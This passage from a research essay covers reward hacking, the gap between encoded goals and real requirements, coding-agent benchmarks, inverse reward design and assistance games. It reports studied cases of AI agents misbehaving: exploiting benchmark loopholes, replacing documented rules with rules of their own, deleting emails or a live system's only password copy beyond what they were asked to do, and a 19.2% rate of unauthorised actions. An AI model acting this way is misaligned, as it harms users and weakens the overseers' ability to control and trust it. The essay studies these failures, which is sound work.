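| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone against bedroom and kitchen: proxy 1 to 0, true reward 1 to 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom against kitchen alone: proxy 2 to 1, true reward 2.5 to 3 |

A proxy that ignores the kitchen is thus harmless if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, but not if the robot can also act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.9. Its expected proxy reward is 0.9 and its expected true reward is 1.9. A second policy always cleans only the attic, so both rewards are 1. Training that moves the robot from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9.

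The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Suppose the available policies include an open set, roughly a region where the probability of every action can vary slightly in any direction. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two sets of weights point in different directions, some small change of policy increases one sum and decreases the other. The result still holds when only policies that score almost as well as possible are considered, because these also include an open set.

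For any finite set of policies, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with at least one other reward function that ranks the policies differently and doesn't treat them all as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on one line.

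The theorem supports the claim that one cannot treat an encoded reward as what stakeholders want. If every gain in the proxy has to be safe, the proxy must rank policies just as the true reward does. But a single reversal between the two rankings makes the pair hackable, however small or unlikely the reversal is. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. In principle, a reward for washing dishes is hackable because a policy could solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot is unlikely to find such a policy. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, which they cite, hackable proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

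The theorem also concerns rankings of policies, whereas a stakeholder may only require a minimum. If the owner of the house requires a clean attic and bedroom, a robot that earns the full proxy reward of 2 for those rooms has met her requirement, even though the proxy is hackable once random policies are available. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to a minimum requirement. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

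Suppose the reference robot cleans each of three rooms with probability 2/3, so it cleans two rooms on average. A robot that maximises a reward for the attic alone may clean only the attic, which is worse than the reference. A robot that maximises a reward for both the attic and the bedroom cleans at least two rooms, so this proxy is not hackable on the less strict definition. But the result depends on the reference. An owner who used to clean all three rooms herself could reasonably complain about both robots.

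### Omitted attributes and wrong models

Optimising a proxy reward function that includes only some of the features that matter can make the true reward arbitrarily low. Skalse and colleagues describe this 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which holds if each further increase in a feature adds less value and requires giving up more of the others.

An invented example has both properties. Let x be how promptly the scheduler arranges meetings and y how much uninterrupted working time the staff have left. Suppose that x² + y² = 100, that the true value is log x + log y (base 10), and that the scheduler's reward is only log x.

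| x | y | Proxy: log x | True value: log x + log y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0.849 | 1.70 |
| 9.9 | 1.41 | 0.996 | 1.15 |
| 9.999 | 0.141 | 1.000 | 0.15 |
| 9.99999 | 0.0141 | 1.000 | −0.85 |

In the last two rows the proxy hardly changes, but the true value falls by 1, and it keeps falling without limit as x approaches 10. Stopping early would avoid most of the loss. The loss is unlimited only because the logarithm makes having no working time infinitely bad. If losing all of their working time did the staff only finite harm, the loss would have a limit too.

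These results are about wrong rewards, which correspond to the requirement gap. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterpart for the model gap. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two models of how the environment responds to actions. The models are exploitable if one ranks a policy π above π′ and the other ranks π′ above π. Suppose a scheduler's model predicts that collecting everyone's timetable will take an hour by e-mail and two hours by telephone. If people really take two days to answer e-mail, the scheduler will prefer the slower method, although its goal is what the organiser wants.

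As with wrong rewards, exploitation of wrong models is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. Wrong models are also harder to make safe than wrong rewards, because restricting the agent to finitely many policies no longer guarantees that a safe, imperfect model exists. The paper offers a weaker guarantee, which tolerates small losses and holds if the agent does not plan too far ahead.

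Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy before deployment. This advice does not depend on the strict definition, but the validation must do more than measure the same reward again.

### Coding tests and maintainers' judgment

Benchmarks for coding agents show how far tests and requirements diverge. SWE-bench gives agents real issues from open-source projects and uses tests to decide whether the agents have resolved them. Krentsel and colleagues cite two audits. In one, reviewers preparing a subset called SWE-bench Verified removed tasks with vague descriptions or tests that rejected valid fixes. In the other, researchers found that 7.8% of the supposedly correct solutions on this subset failed the developers' own tests.

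A valid fix that the tests reject may meet the requirement even though it misses the encoded goal. A solution that passes the benchmark but fails the developers' tests has probably met the goal and missed the requirement. The 7.8% is not an exact count of such solutions, since the developers' tests may also miss faults or reject something harmless. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports a different weakness in a test setup for a related benchmark. Agents could exploit loopholes such as access to a project's history, which the Center then closed.

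Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, instead tries to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. In the original version of its FrontierCode benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode*, a solution passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would reject it for missing. Cognition reports 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, which also cover style and the project's conventions.

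Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives agents instructions that are deliberately less complete than those in many other benchmarks, and some of its criteria test whether the agent has inferred what the instructions leave out. For instance, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, a thorough agent should fix both. An agent that fixes only the part described has followed its instructions, but the user still has the bug in the parallel part.

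| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 points |

In the October 2026 scores, Opus 5.5 has the highest score on the newer version, 45.5%, but this does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of its changes. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores 0, and any other solution gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. A model that scored 70% on 65 of every 100 tasks and 0 on the rest would also average 45.5%, even though 65% of its solutions would pass every blocking criterion.

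Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar shortfall outside open-source projects. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two that lead the group's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees.

The code that maintainers have accepted is also an imperfect guide to what they require. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the original project's change, often because reviewers found subtle errors in that change. During one audit, an agent found a security vulnerability in a project's own code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. They would presumably have rejected that code if they had known about the vulnerability, so their informed judgment reflects the requirement better than their original decision does.

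The FrontierCode criteria are themselves an encoded goal. Maintainers write them in advance, so a new solution may have a fault they did not foresee. If developers trained agents to score well on these criteria, they would need maintainers to review the resulting code to find out whether it had become more acceptable.

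## Treating the goal as evidence of what is required

The maintainers who write criteria for FrontierCode may know that they have overlooked something, but an agent that only optimises those criteria does not account for possible omissions. A designer could instead build a system that treats its encoded goal as evidence of what people require. The system would infer what its designers or users probably wanted, given that they wrote the goal for the situations they had in mind.

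### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a reward function as evidence of what is required. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that rewards short routes and favours dirt over grass. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never thought of and set no penalty for, so it may drive straight in if it maximises her reward function.

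Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she really wants in the environment she is designing for. In symbols:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here w\* is the weights Alice truly puts on features such as grass, w̃ is the weights she wrote down, and M̃ is the environment she had in mind. The symbol ξ is a route the robot takes in M̃ when it pursues w̃, and φ(ξ) lists the route's features, such as the number of grass squares. The expression in square brackets is the route's true value to Alice, and E averages it over the routes the robot might take. The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. If β is 0, she is equally likely to write down any weights.

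Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior, the probability that some set of weights w is the true one:

P(w\* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is the prior probability of w, and φ̃ is the average of the route's features when the robot pursues w̃. Z̃(w) is the sum of the exponential over all the reward functions Alice could have written. Dividing by Z̃(w) stops the robot from favouring a w merely because that w gives every route a high value.

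Suppose (with invented numbers) that β is 1 and Alice could have written only two reward functions. With a grass penalty, the robot keeps to the dirt path, and without one, it cuts across the lawn. If Alice cares about the lawn, the dirt path is worth 2 more to her than the shortcut, and she writes the penalty with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. If she doesn't care, the shortcut is worth 1 more, and she writes the penalty with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. With equal priors, a robot that finds the penalty in its reward function can conclude that she cares about the lawn with probability

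0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 0.77

The robot learns nothing about lava from the same reasoning. No route in Alice's environment crosses lava, so two candidates that differ only in their weight on lava have the same exponential and the same Z̃. Their relative probabilities are therefore the same as in the prior. The robot should be unsure about lava, because Alice was not thinking of it when she chose her weights.

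To plan under this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot samples candidate reward functions from the posterior and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. If three candidates value a lava square at +5, 0 and −10, the robot counts it as −10 and drives around it if the detour loses less reward. Maximising the average reward instead would amount to planning with a single average reward function.

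The experiments used a simulated training map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps that were 5% lava. Robots that used the posterior drove into lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally, even when they had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when software first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the software could mistake lava for a target.

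Because it plans for the worst case, the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that Alice would have liked, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this drawback and expected that robots would need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the robot's evidence includes everything the person does while the two work together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the game for a human and a robot who receive the same reward, which depends on parameters θ. Only the human knows θ, but both players know the prior over it. The human therefore has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, without either being added as a separate objective. If the organiser rejects a meeting on Sunday at six, a scheduler built this way would lower its estimate of how much she likes other early hours.

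A person's decision to stop a robot is also evidence of what she requires. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a related result from the off-switch game, in which a robot that is unsure what the human wants can have a reason to leave its off switch working.

Solving these games takes a lot of computation because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Even so, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies covered fewer than 20 possible goals.

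Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps a player build a house in Minecraft without being given the design, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. A simulated player completed 70.8% of the house in 200 actions alone and 79.8% in 158 actions with the assistant. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) continues the research on smaller games, using a block-building task.

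Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the idea to agents built on language models. Their agent writes down several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if

V(ask) > V(act)

V(ask) is the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the burden on the user of reading the question and replying. V(act) is the expected value of acting now, including the chance that the user will correct the result. On ADAPT, a benchmark of household tasks, the agent satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning agents generally asked for less clarification when given more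 reasoning effort.

### The payment that goes through twice

In all of these games, the person knows what she wants and the machine has to find out. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the person also lacks information. An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and that only the response was lost. If the agent adds the retry and nothing else, the shop will charge many customers twice.

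An agent could weigh two hypotheses about what the owner requires: "retry only" and "retry, but charge once". All the numbers below are invented.

| | Retry only | Retry, but charge once |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of the instruction | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability after reading the instruction | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Likelihood of the payment log | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability after reading the log | 0.18 | 0.82 |

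The instruction makes "charge once" less likely, because an owner who required it might have mentioned it. The likelihood is still 0.5, since she may have taken it for granted or never considered duplicate charges. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "charge once" is then

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.36

The log points the other way. In a shop that needs only a retry, a timeout usually means that no money has moved, so a log full of completed payments would be unusual. In a shop that needs a safeguard, such a log is common. The probability rises to

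(0.36 × 0.8) / (0.64 × 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.8) ≈ 0.82

Whether to build the safeguard also depends on the losses involved. Suppose building it means a loss of 1, and leaving it out means a loss of 10 if the owner required it. Building it is then better when 10p > 1, or p > 0.1, where p is the probability that the owner required it. At p = 0.36, the agent should therefore build it before opening the log. Even if the agent then found from the log that no timed-out payment had gone through, p would fall only to 0.11, so with these numbers reading the log could not change the decision.

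The log matters more when the costs are closer together. If leaving out the safeguard costs only 2, the threshold is 0.5. The instruction alone then favours a plain retry, and the log reverses that. With the log unread, the best choice has an expected cost of 0.36 × 2 ≈ 0.71. The agent has a 35% chance of finding completed payments in the log and building the safeguard, at a cost of 1. Otherwise it leaves the safeguard out, at an expected cost of 0.11 × 2 = 0.22. The average is

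0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.22 ≈ 0.49

Reading the log is therefore worth about 0.22, or a fifth of the safeguard's cost. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the same method to calculate the value of asking the user a question.

### TiGanEval

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, TiGanEval, to test whether agents can work out requirements missing from their instructions. It has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, such as designing a machine-learning experiment. Each task has five "true requirements" that a program can check. The initial instruction covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The instruction may also contain a mistaken idea of the owner's, such as splitting a database command at every comma even though some quoted values contain commas.

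An AI pipeline converted fully specified tasks into this form. Human experts then checked that an agent could infer every requirement from the project's code, records or experiments, and that no file stated any of them outright. A language model plays the owner. If a submission fails, the owner sees one consequence, such as an order charged twice, and writes a new instruction.

Liu and colleagues ran the agents in three conditions.

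- **Literal:** The agent gets the incomplete instruction and orders to treat the owner's requests as the complete specification.
- **Partial:** The agent gets the same instruction but is told that the owner's messages are evidence and may be wrong about causes. It can inspect the project, run experiments and ask the owner questions.
- **Full:** The agent gets the same general orders as in the partial condition, along with an instruction that states every requirement.

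The agent could submit up to four times in the first two conditions and once in the third. A submission succeeds only if it meets all five requirements. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each of the eight strongest models succeeded.

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, fourth submission | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
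| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

These models' first submissions succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the partial instruction than with the full one. The project, tools and tests were the same, so the drop comes from what the agent and the owner knew at the start. It looks especially large because a submission fails if it misses even one requirement. The share of individual requirements met fell by 23 to 43 points.

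Treating the instruction as evidence helped all eight models. On the first submission, they met 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points more of the requirements in the partial condition than in the literal one, and after four submissions the gap was still 7.2 to 24.1 points. But agents in the literal condition were told not to infer additional requirements from the project. The comparison therefore shows that the models could use the evidence when told to, but not how much of it they would use under an ordinary prompt.

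After the first submission, the agents relied mainly on the owner's complaints. By the next submission, they met 37% to 59% of the requirements behind a complaint, but no more than 18% of the remaining requirements that nobody had complained about. In one task, the owner complains that the software left a network connection open. The full instruction is more general. It says the software must close the connection once, whether the reading finishes, fails or stops halfway, never read from it afterwards, and raise an error if anyone tries to read the same response again. An agent can fix the reported case and still violate other parts of this instruction.

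Adding a separate planning step did not raise success rates. Liu and colleagues had three models investigate the project and write a plan before they could edit anything. The success rate fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi-K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

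Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed runs from the partial condition, including some by four smaller models, and assigned each run a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own | 25 |
| The agent's own test run showed the violation, but it never fixed it | 21 |
| The agent repaired the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
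| The agent followed a mistaken belief of the owner's despite contrary records | 10 |
| The agent never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke a requirement that the agent had already met | 4 |
| The run broke down, for example in a loop of identical actions | 24 |

In 72 of the 100 runs, then, the agent mishandled evidence that it had or could have obtained.

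Liu and colleagues looked for such gaps in 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions, and that the other 48% had to come from the user. The annotators knew what the user went on to ask for, which may have made the requirements look more obvious. They also counted evidence from errors and results that appeared during the session, so an agent could not have inferred all of the 52% at the start.

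The SWE-chat users were real people, but the owner in TiGanEval is a language model working from prepared observations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this simulated owner does not reproduce some behaviour of real users, such as volunteering requirements bit by bit. They also fixed the true requirements before any run, which fits the view that requirements depend on facts about a project, but no real owner confirmed that she would hold the agent to all five. The study left out all Claude and Gemini models and newer GPT models such as GPT-6 Astra, so its percentages do not describe the best agents now available.

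### When the user knows the answer

In two other benchmarks from 2026, only the user knows the missing requirements. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 tasks in software engineering and database querying, each with three to five pieces of information removed or obscured. In a database task, the agent might have to count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a stop must be to qualify as quick. The agent can ask a simulated human, who answers only if the question is about one of the missing pieces.

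When given all the information, four models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts. They solved 5–39% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. On the software tasks, their results fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

The benchmark also penalises excessive questions. Its Ask-F1 score combines recall, the share of gaps the agent resolves, with precision, the share of its questions that are relevant:

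Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 score is 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the database tasks, 57.5%. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with rewards based on Ask-F1, and it got better at both asking questions and solving the tasks.

In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user knows the whole task and reveals it over several messages while inspecting the agent's work. On 75 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% with complete instructions and 26.7% in conversation. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. About a third of the failure labels were for technical bugs, and another third were for requirements that the user had stated earlier and the agent never carried out. An agent therefore has to remember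 what the user wants and build it correctly, as well as work out what it is. About 12% of the labels were for requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, which was a fault in the benchmark rather than the agent.

These drops are not directly comparable with the 53 to 67 points in TiGanEval, because the models, tasks and scoring differ. The benchmarks also call for different behaviour. In HiL-Bench, the agent cannot find the definition of a quick pit stop in the database, so it must ask. The agent dealing with the timed-out payments must read the log, because the shop owner cannot explain what happened to them.

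A good question may need both sources. If the agent asked the owner whether the shop may charge a customer twice, she would certainly say no, but she doesn't know the fact that makes the question worth asking. Similarly, when Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions but removed its access to the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps instead of 61%.

### The prior and the likelihood are encoded too

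A system that treats its goal as evidence still needs someone to supply a prior, a likelihood and a rule for acting on the result. Its encoded goal is now, roughly, to do what seems best given these three things. As before, achieving that goal meets the requirement only under certain domain assumptions. In the payment example, one assumption is that owners who require single charges write such an instruction half the time.

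The result can depend heavily on these numbers. If the prior for "charge once" is 0.05 instead of 0.5, its probability is 0.03 after the instruction and 0.19 after the log. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent then builds the safeguard only if it reads the log. The likelihoods matter too. If the prior is 0.5 but the programmer assumes that owners nearly always state everything they require, the likelihood of the instruction under "charge once" might be 0.01. The probability is then only 0.08 even after the log, so the agent leaves out the safeguard. An agent that executes instructions literally behaves as if the likelihood of the instruction under "charge once" were zero.

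More evidence can correct a poor prior, but only for hypotheses that the prior includes. If nobody thinks of "charge once", its probability stays zero however many duplicate charges appear in the log. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise don't expect inverse reward design to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a good approximation of the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later development of the method, also relies on a prior over true rewards. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines the consequences for assistance games, where a robot with a wrong prior, or a wrong set of candidate rewards, may never converge on the true reward and can do harm when it overrides a human's instructions because of its mistaken belief.

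Language models make it easier to come up with hypotheses because they can write new ones during a task. An agent might generate the hypothesis of duplicate charges without help from the programmer. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues warn that intentions expressed in words may have no trustworthy prior or robust likelihood. They note that a model's own probabilities can change with irrelevant details such as typing errors or text length. Their agent instead uses a language model to score each hypothesis, so its conclusions depend on that model's judgment.

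*The Specification Trap (2025)* raises a deeper objection to assistance games, which assume that the human has a true utility function and that the machine is uncertain only about which one it is. If some human values cannot be compared on any common scale, no such function exists. This is a serious problem for a system meant to serve all of a person's values, or those of many people. It matters less for the payment module, where the agent only has to predict whether the owner would accept duplicate charges.

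The evidential approach therefore still encodes a goal. Its advantage is that this goal allows for mistakes in what people wrote, and that a complaint or a log entry can change what the system does without anyone reprogramming it.

### Many requirements in place of one objective

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose replacing the single objective with a large collection of requirements. They call the framework Aligned-PAC, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how well a program trained on examples will do on new ones.

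They start from a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose that model A predicts people's position on wide, empty roads slightly better than model B, but is much worse at avoiding rare hazards. Model A may get the better average score because nearly all driving is routine. In Aligned-PAC, routine driving and hazards are separate requirements. Each has a loss function ℓ that measures failure, a distribution D of situations in which it applies, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable loss. Training aims to find a system h with a low value of

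P( average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ )

This is the probability that h violates a requirement drawn at random from the collection. Once the car imitates people well enough on wide roads, imitating them even better there cannot make up for hitting an obstacle. For the payment module, one requirement might be that at least 99% of timed-out orders are eventually paid, and another that the shop charges no order twice. Both can visibly fail, as Chopra demanded in 2012.

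Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then ask whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets others from the same collection. They prove how much testing is needed to find out. For losses between 0 and 1, one of their tests draws

2 ln(1/δ) / ε requirements

at random, tries each in ln 2 / (2γ²) fresh situations, and accepts the system only if it passes every time. A system that exceeds the threshold by more than γ on more than a fraction ε of the requirements will then pass with probability at most δ. With ε and δ both 0.05 and γ at 0.1, the test needs 120 requirements and 35 situations for each, or 4,200 trials.

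Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method that repeatedly puts more weight on the requirements the system is failing. Under fairly strong assumptions about the learning algorithm, the method produces a combination of models that meets all the training requirements. The guarantee does not cover requirements outside the training set, and they leave open when success on the training requirements will carry over to others.

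The tests give information only about the collection of requirements somebody chose. If that collection contains no requirement about duplicate charges, no amount of sampling will reveal the problem. If it does contain one, that requirement may still have too little weight. Suppose it makes up 1% of the collection. A random test of 120 requirements will miss it with probability 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30, and a module that violates only this requirement still satisfies the 5% limit. In Chopra's terms, a compulsory requirement belongs in the designated set, and the system must meet it however many others it meets.

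The theorems also assume that the tested requirements are drawn independently from the whole collection, but the requirements in an instruction are not a random sample. The shop owner left out single charging because she did not know what happened to timed-out payments, so success on the requirements she stated is poor evidence about the one she omitted. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could look for missing requirements, but caution that it might share the blind spots of the system it is testing.

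### Requirements that the agent invents

An agent that infers requirements can infer them wrongly. In 25 of the 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent replaced a documented rule with its own and defended that rule in later submissions. This is not the rate for all runs, but it shows that an agent can follow its own guess even when it has been told to consult the evidence and has access to the right rule.

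Telling the agent to follow the owner more closely would not always help. In the first group of runs, the agent gave too much weight to its own ideas, but in 10 other runs it gave too much to the owner's, adopting a mistaken belief that the project's records contradicted.

The owner can catch some invented requirements if the agent reports each requirement with the evidence for it. She can check a claim such as "I made sure each order is charged once, because the log shows completed payments after timeouts." She would also see when the agent had no evidence beyond a general idea of what shops need. She might still overlook a mistake in a long list. The agent would also have to identify its own assumptions reliably, and many of the failed runs suggest this is difficult.

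### What an inferred requirement allows an agent to do

Suppose the agent correctly infers that the shop must not charge anyone twice, and finds 300 past customers who were charged twice. The owner would probably want them to get their money back, but that does not mean the agent may issue the refunds. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* puts it, "a mandate is not only an inferred preference". The owner might need to inform her accountant first or check whether the bank has already reversed some of the payments, or she might want to make the decision herself.

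*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a similar case. Emily asks an agent to suggest e-mails to archive or delete. It makes the suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes some promotional messages. She loses nothing important, and the agent may have judged her preferences perfectly, but she had asked only for suggestions.

To measure such behaviour, Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their authority. They ran four models in a total of 24 configurations, for 6,864 runs. The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the runs, with rates for individual configurations ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.1% against 19.3%). The rate in everyday use may well be lower, because the tasks were based on cases where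 agents had already overstepped.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The simulated user refused any unauthorised action that an agent proposed, so asking could directly prevent a violation. The difference may also arise because more cautious agents ask more and overstep less.

The harm can be much greater than in Emily's case. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, to clean up a folder. Claude Code deleted the junk files, but also the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The task still passed a check that covered only whether the junk files were gone.

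A user does not have to spell out every step, and *Overeager Coding Agents* counts actions that a request implicitly permits as authorised. The shop owner asked for a retry module, so a check inside the module that prevents a second charge is plausibly part of the job. But refunds move her money and concern orders she never mentioned. The agent can build the check, tell her about the 300 customers and let her decide on the refunds.
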